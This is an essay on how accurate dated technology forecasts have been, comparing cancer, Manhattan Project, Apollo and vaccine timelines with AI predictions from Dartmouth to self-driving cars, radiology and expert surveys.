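At 1.5 percent a year, *n* is about 43, which gives 2067.

| Annual fall | Where it comes from | Year the rate reaches 73 | Fall from 146 by 2047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Trend, 2001–2023 | 2067 | 33% |
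| 1.7% | Latest year, 2023–2024 | 2062 | 36% |
| 2.3% | Trend, 2016–2019 | 2052 | 44% |
| 2.8% | Needed from 2024 | 2047 | 50% |

The stretch factor is 1.8 on the first row and 1.2 on the third. The slower figure looks like the better guide, because Siegel and colleagues' analysis, which has four more years of data than NCI's, fits a single trend of 1.5 percent from 2001 on, with no lasting acceleration. The acceleration before the pandemic may have been brief, or the pandemic may have interrupted it by delaying diagnoses.

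By late 2026 the goal had not been formally dropped, but Biden, its sponsor, had left office in January 2025. NCI's plan for the 2026 budget year still named the target and linked it to increased funding, while the Trump administration proposed cuts to the National Institutes of Health, NCI's parent agency. NCI did pay out all its grant funding for 2026, but as of November its next budget was unsettled, with a stopgap due to expire on 11 December. If the goal fails, its supporters will be able to blame the funding, as fusion researchers did, although the numbers already made the goal look unlikely when Sharpless spoke.

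A new technology could still break the trend, as effective drugs for advanced melanoma did. The melanoma death rate had been flat for more than twenty years when they arrived. It then fell by almost 6 percent a year between 2013 and 2017, before the decline slowed to 1.2 percent a year. Dario Amodei has suggested that AI could help cure most major diseases in five to ten years, which would presumably include the common cancers. Even halving the death rate for all cancers combined in ten years would require a fall of 6.7 percent a year, faster than the decline in melanoma deaths during its best four years.

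## The atomic bomb and the Moon landing: dates that were met

The cancer campaigners of 1969 wanted to copy the Moon programme, which had just succeeded. A reference class containing only fusion, brain simulation and cancer would omit such successes and make every new promise look likely to be late. The genome sequence, the atomic bomb, the Moon landing and the first Covid-19 vaccines all arrived on time, and the planners of each left dated forecasts.

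### A bomb in three or four years

An atomic bomb brings together enough uranium-235 or plutonium for a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it was slow and expensive. Reactors can make plutonium from ordinary uranium, but nobody had run one before December 1942.

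British physicists finished the MAUD Committee's *Report by M.A.U.D. Committee on the Use of Uranium for a Bomb* in July 1941. It passed on a chemical company's estimate that a plant costing about £5 million could produce the material for a first bomb by the end of 1943 if no major unforeseen difficulty arose.

American scientists were more cautious. In November 1941 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences (1941) reported that, with all possible effort, the country might have bombs in significant quantities within three or four years. The panel estimated $50 million to $100 million for the separation plant and about $30 million for everything else. It could say only that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235.

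A year later Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American wartime research, attached chances to his dates in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942). These were for starting to make bombs at a rate of one a month:

- before June 1944, an extremely small chance
- before January 1945, a somewhat better chance
- by the end of June 1945, a good chance

The first bomb exploded in a test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, two weeks after the last of those dates. American aircraft dropped two more, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, in August. Bush's summary was a little more optimistic than his detailed schedule and put the start of production around the end of 1944. Using that date gives a stretch factor of 1.3 instead of 1.0.

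The cost estimates were much worse. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* gives a total of $2.2 billion by 1946, about 15 times an early estimate of $148 million. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, points out that even Bush's December 1942 estimate of $400 million was too low by a factor of five. Hardly anyone in Congress knew what the money was for, so nobody could stop the project for going over budget.

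Much of the money went to pursuing several production methods at once, in case some failed. In March 1942 Bush told President Franklin Roosevelt, in *Bush’s Letter to Roosevelt* (1942), that he expected to pick the most promising methods by the summer. By December he had dropped only one of four, and the government went on to build three major plants at once. Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, recalled that the planners expected at least one method to fail, but none did. If each of three methods has an independent 60 percent chance of working in time, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 percent. In a schedule that needs every step to go right, by contrast, each uncertain step lowers the chance of finishing on time.

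### The Moon before 1970

In May 1961 John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back by the end of the decade. Only one American had been in space by then, for 15 minutes. According to American Spacecraft's *The NASA Position*, NASA's original estimate was 1967. Its head, James Webb, knew that space projects tended to miss their target dates, so he suggested promising the end of the decade to allow two more years for problems.

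NASA's internal target remained late 1967. When Kennedy asked about going faster, NASA (1962) replied that the chance of meeting a target set so far ahead was no better than fifty-fifty, but that the odds of landing within the decade were excellent. Webb, who signed the letter, explained that the 1967 date was meant to keep people working hard and should not be treated as a certain forecast. NASA could bring the target forward by six months for an extra $427 million, or by a year for about $1.7 billion over two years and a much riskier "crash" effort.

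Apollo was behind schedule and well over budget when George Mueller took charge of NASA's crewed flights in September 1963, according to Missouri S&T's *George Mueller*. That month two NASA engineers, John Disher and Adelbert Tischler, told him that a landing within the decade was unlikely at an acceptable risk, and that the first attempt would probably come in late 1971. Mueller decided to save time by testing the whole rocket at once instead of stage by stage. Congress then cut NASA's budget request by more than 10 percent. Webb had told Congress he was confident of the date, but the following spring he would say only that it was possible if everything went well, according to Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*.

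In January 1967 a fire during an Apollo ground test killed three astronauts, and NASA flew no crew until October 1968. But two Americans landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969, five months before the end-of-decade deadline.

Apollo has a stretch factor of 0.95 against Kennedy's deadline and 1.3 against the internal target in Webb's 1962 letter. NASA missed that target by more than a year and a half but still met Kennedy's deadline, because Webb had left a margin between them. Someone scoring a date from an AI company would need to know whether it is a working target or a promise with a margin built in.

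Apollo was also well funded. The Congressional Research Service calculates that it took 2.2 percent of federal spending in its peak year, compared with 1 percent for the Manhattan Project. Kiplinger's *Why We Think NASA's Budget Is Huge (When It's Really Tiny)* gives a higher figure of about 4.4 percent, which covers all of NASA.

### Mars in the 1980s

Two months after the landing, the Space Task Group, chaired by Vice President Spiro Agnew, offered Richard Nixon a choice of plans. The most expensive would send people to Mars in 1983, a cheaper one would send them in 1986, and a third left the date open. Nixon set no date for Mars. Of the large new projects in the plans, he approved only the space shuttle, in 1972.

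The first two dates have stretch factors of at least 4.1 and 3.4 if we treat them as plain forecasts, but like the fusion planners' five schedules, they were options with set costs that nobody funded. The United States had already beaten the Soviet Union to the Moon, so the political reason for Apollo was gone. NASA's share of federal spending had fallen by about half between 1966 and 1969, before the panel reported. By 2025 it was about 0.35 percent, according to The Planetary Society.

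Money may not have been the only obstacle. In 1969 nobody had spent more than two weeks in space, and the planned trip to Mars would have taken nearly two years. We don't know whether the engineers behind the Moon landing could have gotten people to Mars on time with the budget they wanted.

Artemis, NASA's current programme to return people to the Moon, is a better test of the effect of less funding because NASA has already achieved the same goal. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, estimates that Apollo cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars up to its first landing, and projects roughly $105 billion for Artemis. In 2019 the White House told NASA to land a crew by 2024, but NASA missed that date.

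### A vaccine in nine months

In early March 2020 Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known infectious disease scientist, said that a Covid-19 vaccine would take a year to a year and a half. American regulators authorised the first one nine months later, on 11 December 2020, which gives a stretch factor of about 0.6. Paul Offit, who had co-invented a rotavirus vaccine, had thought Fauci's forecast ridiculously optimistic. The fastest vaccine until then, for mumps, had taken about four years in the 1960s.

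A forecaster who relied on the record of earlier vaccines would have been wrong by years about the COVID-19 vaccine. Those earlier vaccines were developed under ordinary conditions, in which developers had to raise money, finish one trial before planning the next, and wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease. In 2020 governments removed most of the financial risk and companies overlapped their trials. The virus was so widespread that a trial with more than 40,000 people gave a clear result in under four months.

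Researchers also had a head start because they had studied related coronaviruses for years and knew which viral protein a vaccine should imitate. HIV was a much harder target. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. There is still no approved HIV vaccine, mainly because the virus mutates quickly and people's immune systems almost never clear it.

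Manufacturing was slower than the science. In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed, which backed six vaccine candidates and paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. It aimed to deliver 300 million doses by January 2021. Companies had released about 64 million by the end of that month, and the total didn't reach 300 million until around the end of April.

### Why these dates held

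| Forecast | Promise | Due | Result | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAUD Committee, July 1941 | Material for a bomb | End of 1943 | July 1945 | 1.6 |
| National Academy of Sciences, November 1941 | Bombs in quantity | 1944–1945 | August 1945 | 1.1 |
| Bush, December 1942 | Good chance of bomb production | June 1945 | July–August 1945 | 1.0 |
| Kennedy, 1961 | Moon landing | End of 1969 | July 1969 | 0.95 |
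| NASA's internal target, 1962 | Moon landing | Late 1967 | July 1969 | 1.3 |
| Fauci, March 2020 | Covid-19 vaccine | March–September 2021 | December 2020 | 0.6 |
| Operation Warp Speed, May 2020 | 300 million doses | January 2021 | About April 2021 | 1.4 |

Even the worst of these predictions was better than almost any made about fusion. Each project had one deliverable that a single test could confirm, and the government was the customer. Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* quotes researchers who say that success did not depend on large numbers of people and firms adopting the technology. The vaccines depended more on adoption, since they worked only for people who agreed to take them. The goals were also not a random sample of hard problems. According to NASA, Kennedy chose the Moon partly because he wanted a goal the United States had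 a good chance of reaching first.

The basic science was also largely in place, though that's easy to say once a project has succeeded. Experts' judgments from beforehand are better evidence. In December 1942 the physicists advising Bush estimated at least a 95 percent chance that uranium-235 would explode. By contrast, when Markram promised a simulated brain, many neuroscientists outside his project thought the goal was premature.

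Money clearly helped, but the National Cancer Institute tripled its budget in five years without coming close to a cure, and ITER's members paid for a machine that is still unfinished. Money sped up the work when people knew what to build, or at least had a short list of things to try. The bomb and vaccine programmes used it to try the options on such a list in parallel. Apollo did less of this, and Webb's 1962 letter listed the parallel development of alternative components as something the crash programme would have to add. Apollo relied mostly on the two spare years in its schedule to protect against failure.

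### "Never" and "not soon"

Some experts have instead been too pessimistic. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic energy as "moonshine". In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", and in December 1942 he directed the first one. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later, a stretch factor of 0.04.

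The philosopher Toby Ord uses these cases in his book *The Precipice* to argue that we should not bet our lives on eminent scientists' confident denials. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had earlier used the same cases to argue that AGI could arrive without a warning that everyone would recognise.

In *Failures in technology forecasting?*, Aird (2020) largely agrees with their conclusions but thinks the cases are weaker than they look. Rutherford's remark annoyed the physicist Leo Szilard into looking for a way to prove him wrong, and Rutherford may have been trying to hide a possible weapon. Wright told his story in 1908, after he was famous, and may have been remembering a moment of frustration. When asked what he meant by "remote", Fermi said ten percent. An expert who gives ten inventions a ten percent chance each should expect about one to happen, and people will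 remember that one.

Commenters on Aird's essay defended Ord and Yudkowsky. One argued that technology is even harder to predict if denying that a discovery is possible can provoke someone into making it. Another pointed out that "remote possibility" misleads listeners even if the speaker privately means ten percent. That is a good reason to ask experts for numbers, but it makes Fermi's case more a failure of communication than of judgement.

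Aird's most serious objection is that Ord and Yudkowsky probably picked examples that suited their argument. Someone who searched hard enough would find four bad denials whether experts were usually right or usually wrong. One commenter replied that there may be few cases to pick from. If there have been only about a hundred really important technologies, and flight and the bomb both surprised nearly everyone, then the chance of such a surprise is at least 2 percent. That figure is a useful minimum, but it doesn't measure how often experts who say "not soon" are wrong.

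To find that out, we would also have to count the sceptics who were right. They include the scientists who thought in 1955 that Bhabha's date for fusion was too optimistic, and the neuroscientists who protested against the Human Brain Project in 2014. People rarely quote them because it isn't very interesting to read that someone correctly predicted nothing would happen soon.

Denials may also fail for a common reason. *Technology Forecasting*, an essay on the website gwern.net, suggests that pessimists fix on one way an invention might work, find a step that looks too hard, and conclude that the invention will never happen, even though any one of several other routes would work. The Manhattan Project fits this well, since it had several ways to make its explosive. The argument is weaker when every route faces the same obstacle, as in brain simulation, where data about living neurons is missing.

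## Missed dates in AI, from 1956 to self-driving cars

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) gave artificial intelligence its name in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in the summer of 1956 studying how machines could use language, form abstractions, improve themselves and solve problems that only people could then solve. They estimated that a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these in a summer.

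The Rockefeller Foundation was more cautious. The mathematician John McCarthy requested $13,500, and the foundation offered $7,500 for five weeks as a "modest gamble", according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. Hertog (2026) reports that about 20 people took part, some for only a few hours. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), McCarthy recalled that there was no real joint work and called the direct scientific results meagre. The money came through only in December, when most people already had summer plans, and he thought he should have aimed for 1957.

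The workshop's written promise is too vague to score. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought results from a program that proved theorems in logic, but they had started work on it before the workshop. Ideas exchanged that summer later contributed to a program for proving theorems in geometry and to Lisp, a programming language that AI researchers used for decades. A generous judge could call any of these a significant advance. McCarthy had hoped for more, and Hertog quotes him as expecting to have a model of a thinking machine nearly ready to program by the summer of 1956.

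*AI prediction case study 1* warns against hindsight bias in judging the proposal. That is fair, since the proposers had no earlier AI projects to compare theirs with. But they wrote that the major obstacle was a lack of good programs, more than a lack of computing capacity. Today's most capable systems needed both new methods and vastly more computing power than anyone had in 1956.

### Simon's twenty years

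Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* puts the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. Simon, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, made some of the boldest forecasts of the period. In 1958 he and Newell predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, according to the University at Buffalo's *Philosophy of Computer Science*. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In a 1965 book, quoted by AGIRecord, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do".

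Simon had made a similar forecast in 1960, which *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) examines. He expected that in "much less than twenty-five years" people would have the technical ability to replace humans in every function of an organisation. He added that this did not establish how they would use it. Suppose computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic, but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. Simon would then expect bookkeepers to become a smaller share of a firm's employees and stenographers a larger one, although the machines beat both. By this reasoning, even if we knew when AGI would arrive, we would not know when people would lose their jobs to it.

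Simon also thought that machines were much further from replacing eyes, hands and legs than from matching human problem-solving, which makes his date for all human work harder to defend. Still, in a 1994 interview that Langlois cites, he said that all his predictions had come true except the one about chess, which was off by only a factor of 4. The factor turned out to be 3.9 when Deep Blue won three years later.

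### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. The planners wanted machines that could hold a conversation, translate languages, interpret pictures and give expert advice. The ministry spent about ¥54 billion ($400 million).

The researchers based their design on logic programming, in which people write down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. To make this fast enough, they built machines with many processors that could apply rules at the same time. They aimed for between 100 million and 1 billion logical steps per second, and by 1992 their prototypes had reached roughly 100 million.

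But faster inference did not give computers the knowledge they needed to understand ordinary language, and writing that knowledge down as rules was far too slow. Ordinary computers had also improved so much that companies had little reason to buy the special machines. The ministry eventually gave the software away. The project had built its main product on time without reaching the larger goal that product was meant to serve, much as the Human Brain Project later did with its computing infrastructure.

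| Forecast | Promise | Due | Result | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | Computer chess champion | 1968 | 1997 | 3.9 |
| Simon, 1960 | Ability to replace people in any function | Before 1985 | Not by 2026 | At least 2.6 |
| Simon, 1965 | Any work a person can do | 1985 | Not by 2026 | At least 3 |
| Fifth Generation, 1982 | Fast inference machines | 1992 | 1992 | 1.0 |
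| Fifth Generation, 1982 | Conversation, translation, understanding pictures | 1992 | About 2023 | About 4 |

The last row uses the year when chatbots that could do all three became widely available. Those chatbots learned from huge collections of text and images, so the Japanese researchers would have missed the date even with much faster inference machines.

### Ninety-five forecasts

A list of famous mistakes is open to the objection Aird raised about Ord and Yudkowsky's examples, which is that someone chose them. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examines a much larger collection of 257 predictions about AI since 1950, which two researchers had found by searching the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for roughly human-level AI.

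Armstrong reduced each of these predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster assigned a 50 percent probability, or the median answer to a survey. Some people had predicted only a superhuman AI or one slightly below human level, and he used their dates unchanged.

Of the 95 forecasts, 34 put AI between 16 and 25 years away. One popular explanation is that this is close enough to make the work seem relevant, but far enough away that nobody can prove the forecaster wrong until late in their career. Armstrong and Sotala found less support for the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

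Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that Armstrong and Sotala's most striking finding, that experts and non-experts made almost identical forecasts, rested on a misread spreadsheet. The data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a forecast relied on "expert authority", so an expert who gave reasons could count as a non-expert. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post of the same name, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the mistake because the data were public.

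Armstrong then regrouped the forecasts by the forecasters' occupations:

| Group | 10–25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups clearly differ, although each is small. People working on AGI expected it soonest, perhaps because they knew more about it or because optimists are more likely to choose that work. The data cannot separate these explanations.

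The clustering holds up better. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates and other doubtful entries, leaving 65 forecasts, and found that people before and after 2000 predicted AI a similar number of years ahead. The correlation between the year of a forecast and the predicted wait was 0.13. If the whole field were one forecaster, its remaining-time slope would be close to 0, though most of the forecasts were made within twenty years of one another.

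AI Impacts also found that people who volunteered a public forecast gave dates about ten years earlier than similar people who answered surveys. The gap may have been larger in Simon's time. All six public forecasts from before 1980 were unusually optimistic, but most computer scientists in a 1970s survey of about ten times as many people did not expect human-level AI by 2014. A discount based on famous quotations would therefore be too large to apply to survey forecasts.

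The collection can't yet show how late a typical forecast is. By 2012 only 15 of the 95 forecasts had failed, mostly old ones, and nearly all the others were not yet due. The median predicted date is 2030, which will be about right if Hassabis is correct that AGI is two to three years away.

Armstrong and Sotala suggest that a predicted date deserves more trust when the remaining work is "grind", meaning work that mainly takes time and money, than when it needs a new insight. Managers are fairly good at estimating grind, but nobody is good at predicting when someone will have an insight. Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859 that they thought would probably not be solved soon.

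### Thirty-one dates for self-driving cars

By 2012, prototype self-driving cars were already driving on public roads, and companies seemed to need only to make them more reliable. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) list 31 dated predictions about self-driving cars. The list is part of their argument about transformative AGI, in which they multiply the probabilities of ten necessary steps. They grade 27 of the predictions as too optimistic and leave four open. Three of those four dates have since passed, and the remaining prediction, from Uber's chief executive, is for 2030.

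A few rows are doubtful. The Simon row appears to be his 1965 forecast about all human work. Another, dated 1973, gives the view of only 25 percent of surveyed experts, so it is a poor guide to what experts as a whole expected.

Eight rows in the list are forecasts by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. He put self-driving two years away in 2015 and again in 2017, one year away in each year from 2018 to 2021, and within the current year in 2022 and 2023. From the first forecast to the last, the predicted wait fell by 0.25 years per calendar year, a slope of −0.25. Counting all eight as separate failures would give one man's optimism a quarter of the list's total weight.

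Without Musk, the list has 17 forecasts from 2012 to 2017, 16 from companies or their leaders and one from a Stanford panel. The median forecast was for five years ahead. Whether the forecasts were right depends on what each one predicted. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. By the end of 2024 anyone could also use it in San Francisco and Los Angeles, but no car can yet drive itself everywhere people drive.

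| Goal | Reached | Forecasts met | Median stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public driverless service in one area | 2020 | 12 of 17 | 1.0 |
| The same in several large cities | 2024 | 2 of 17 | 1.8 |
| Driverless cars everywhere | Not by December 2026 | 0 of the 16 due | At least 2.25 |

The first row is too generous, because most of these people were promising their own company's cars, and Waymo's success doesn't make Ford's forecast correct. Uber and Lyft had given up developing self-driving cars by 2021, and Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, closed in 2022. The last row may be too harsh, since few forecasters can have meant every road in the world. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that some predictions might count as true if pilot taxi services were enough.

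The same ambiguity affects sceptics' predictions. Allyn-Feuer lists among his successes a 2016 prediction that "Level 4" cars would not be commercialised, or close to it, by 2021. A Level 4 car needs no human driver within a limited area, and Waymo was selling rides in such cars in 2020. His prediction was right for the car industry as a whole, but wrong if one small service counts as commercialisation.

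Older forecasts missed their dates by any of these standards. In 1956, General Motors predicted self-driving cars for 1976, which gives a stretch factor of 3.2 even if the Phoenix service counts as fulfilling the prediction.

### What half a million rides a week leaves out

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders explain the delay by comparing driving with chess and Go. A program can play those games against itself at almost no cost, and Google DeepMind's AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours. A car company has to collect much of its experience on real roads, which takes years and costs billions of dollars. The hardest situations are also rare, so a car can perform well in a demonstration long before it is safe without a driver.

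In 2023 they were unsure whether AI drivers would match people on quality and cost even by 2043. Waymo now has strong evidence on quality. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week.

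Fortune also reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways that month, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that the company had issued two safety recalls by the end of the month, and that one still had no fix. Americans take hundreds of millions of car trips a day, so Waymo's share of them is still far below one in a thousand.

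Simon's 1960 essay helps explain why the service started in a few cities. He wrote that designers can help a machine cope with a complicated environment by making the machine more flexible or by simplifying the environment. Langlois's example of a simplified environment is the railway, which works well because someone has laid tracks. Waymo avoids some of the difficulty of driving everywhere by choosing where its cars operate, but it faces more of that difficulty each time it expands.

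*A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) gives separate dates for when a service starts and when it becomes widespread. The dates are 2026 and 2029 for mining and other industrial vehicles, and 2051 and 2081 for robo-taxis. Waymo was already selling rides when the paper came out, so 2051 makes sense only on a very strict reading of the paper's requirement that the cars need minimal remote supervision. But a first service could plausibly precede general use by decades, and the same would apply to AGI and transformative AI.

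### The radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, advised people to stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders quote him as calling it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. He based his advice about the profession on this prediction about accuracy.

The prediction about accuracy has held up fairly well, at least for breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. But the results came about five years after Hinton's deadline. The trial also tested radiologists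 working with AI, so it can't show that the software would do better alone, and it covered only one kind of scan.

Hinton's conclusion about the profession was wrong. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology, about 1,200, and still had trouble filling radiology jobs. A young doctor who ignored Hinton in 2016 would have finished training around 2021 and found plenty of work. Radiologists also advise other doctors, decide which scans patients need and carry out procedures, so they still have much to do when images are read faster. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

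He could still be right about the direction. Interim results from the Swedish trial, which ecancer reported again in January 2026, showed that AI cut the work of reading scans by 44 percent. If hospitals achieved the same reduction on every kind of scan, they would need to perform 79 percent more scans to keep the same number of radiologists busy reading them.

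## AI forecasts since 2016 checked against results

A discount would have improved Simon's forecasts and most of the forecast dates for self-driving cars. It would have made many forecasts since 2016 worse, because AI reached milestones sooner than researchers and professional forecasters expected. The main exceptions are forecasts by people who run AI companies, which have usually been too early. Nobody can check forecasts of AGI while people disagree about whether it has arrived, so the evidence comes from forecasts of narrower abilities and a few economic figures.

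### Three surveys of researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace emailed a survey to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. According to Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, 352 of them (21 percent) answered. She repeated the survey in 2022, when about 740 people answered (17 percent), and again in 2023, when she included authors from more conferences and journals and 2,778 answered (about 15 percent). Nobody knows whether those who didn't reply expected AI sooner or later than those who did.

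Grace asked researchers about human-level AI in two ways. In one version, they estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the other, they first considered particular jobs and then estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The two questions should have similar answers, since occupations are made up of tasks.

| Median date for a 50% chance | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | Slope, 2016–2022 | Slope, 2016–2023 |
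|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2061 | 2059 | 2047 | −1.3 | −3.0 |
| Every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 | +3.3 | −4.1 |

In 2016, changing only the question's wording moved the median forecast by 77 years. Doubling the 45-year wait forecast under the first wording would have moved it by only 45 years.

For the question about tasks, the slope up to 2022 was a little steeper than −1, the slope of a forecast that stays on schedule, whereas the trend lines for fusion had slopes of only −0.25 and −0.43. But for the question about occupations, the goal moved further away over the same years. Between 2022 and 2023, the median moved closer by 12 years for tasks and 48 years for occupations. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two surveys, so the steep slopes in the last column mostly reflect that one surprise.

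### Thirty-two milestones

Grace also asked about 32 narrower achievements, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. When Alexander graded the 2016 answers in 2023, he found that AI had reached six milestones too early and six too late, and he called the researchers' accuracy "mind-boggling". (Two of the six early ones, transcribing speech and building a 3D model from a video, appear as not yet reached in his next table.)

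The results look worse when his table is sorted by due date. Of the eleven milestones with a median date of 2023 or earlier, AI had reached only five. Scoring only those eleven would suggest that AI was behind schedule and that the forecasts needed a discount, but it would leave out six milestones that AI reached early, such as writing simple Python programs, which were not due until 2026. Any collection of forecasts whose dates have passed has this bias, including those about fusion and cancer, because a forecast that comes true decades early is easy to leave out.

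The researchers surveyed in 2022 did far worse. AI reached nine of the milestones by early 2023, all sooner than the median forecast. Three had already happened when Grace sent out the questions. The researchers expected AI to be able to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although the program Pluribus had beaten top professionals in 2019. About three months after the survey, ChatGPT met five more milestones that the median forecasts had put four to ten years away. For a five-year forecast, coming true in three months means a stretch factor of 0.05.

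Alexander suspects that many researchers gave a wait that sounded reasonable for a problem of that difficulty, without calculating it, and gave much the same wait six years later. The median milestone's date slipped by three years between the two surveys, a slope of −0.5. If a fusion programme had that slope, we would infer a stretch factor of 2 and expect it to finish late, but these milestones arrived early. A shallow slope can therefore come from forecasters repeating a comfortable number as well as from a goal that is receding.

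Applying the same discount to every 2022 forecast also could not have corrected their order. The order in which researchers expected milestones was only weakly correlated, at 0.1 to 0.2, with the order in which they happened. In both surveys, researchers gave one of the earliest dates to AI beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, which it had still not done when Alexander wrote.

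The largest errors were in mathematics. In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top journals by 2066, and in 2022 the median forecast was 2037. In November 2026 researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Armstrong and Sotala's example of a problem that needs a new insight. If the proof counts, the stretch factors are at most 0.2 and 0.3. Grace's full question also required AI to think of such theorems itself and prove them routinely, which one proof of an existing conjecture doesn't show. The proof is still far beyond what most of her respondents expected by now.

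### The forecasters who applied a discount

Researchers may know their subject without being good at forecasting, so the Forecasting Research Institute recruited both subject experts and skilled forecasters for its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some of the 169 participants were experts on AI and other global risks. The others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on politics and economics. Participants spent four months forecasting in teams, explaining their reasoning and trying to change one another's minds. They last updated their forecasts in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

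Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to four AI results that then happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
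| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the odds against this at about 42 to 1, and the experts at about 11 to 1. Discounting either group's probability further would have made the forecast less accurate.

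Some participants cited AI's past as a reason for caution. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* collects the teams' arguments about AGI. One team noted that people had been making optimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years. Another pointed to driverless cars, where the first 90 percent of the problem had taken about 10 percent of the work. A third defended a probability of AGI by 2030 close to zero by arguing that predictions tend to be "wildly optimistic".

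These were sensible outside views, but they concerned longer-range questions than the olympiad. The arguments from AI's history and from driverless cars were about when a single system would pass a set of tests, including convincing people in a two-hour conversation that it is human. The median superforecaster expected that in 2060. The argument for a probability close to zero was about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of an influential book on superintelligence, will say by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters' median probability for that was 1 percent. Nobody has shown that the same reasoning lowered their forecasts for the olympiad. But the tournament is the closest thing to a test of the discount, and the participants who were most sceptical of AI did worst on the AI questions that have been settled.

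The superforecasters and experts weren't sceptical about technology in general, since both groups overestimated progress in carbon capture and hydrogen. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.6 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. To capture carbon, companies have to raise money and build plants, whereas a software company can raise a test score by training a better model. The economic effects of AI may depend more on work like financing and building plants than on raising test scores.

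The participants did expect those effects to be slower. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 13 percent chance of AGI by 2070, but only a 3.8 percent chance of transformative AI by then, which the survey defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15 percent. World output has lately been growing by about 3 percent a year, so nothing has yet contradicted that forecast. The exact figure is hard to take seriously, though, because the same people gave a 3 percent chance of such growth by 2100, and an event can't be less likely by 2100 than by 2070.

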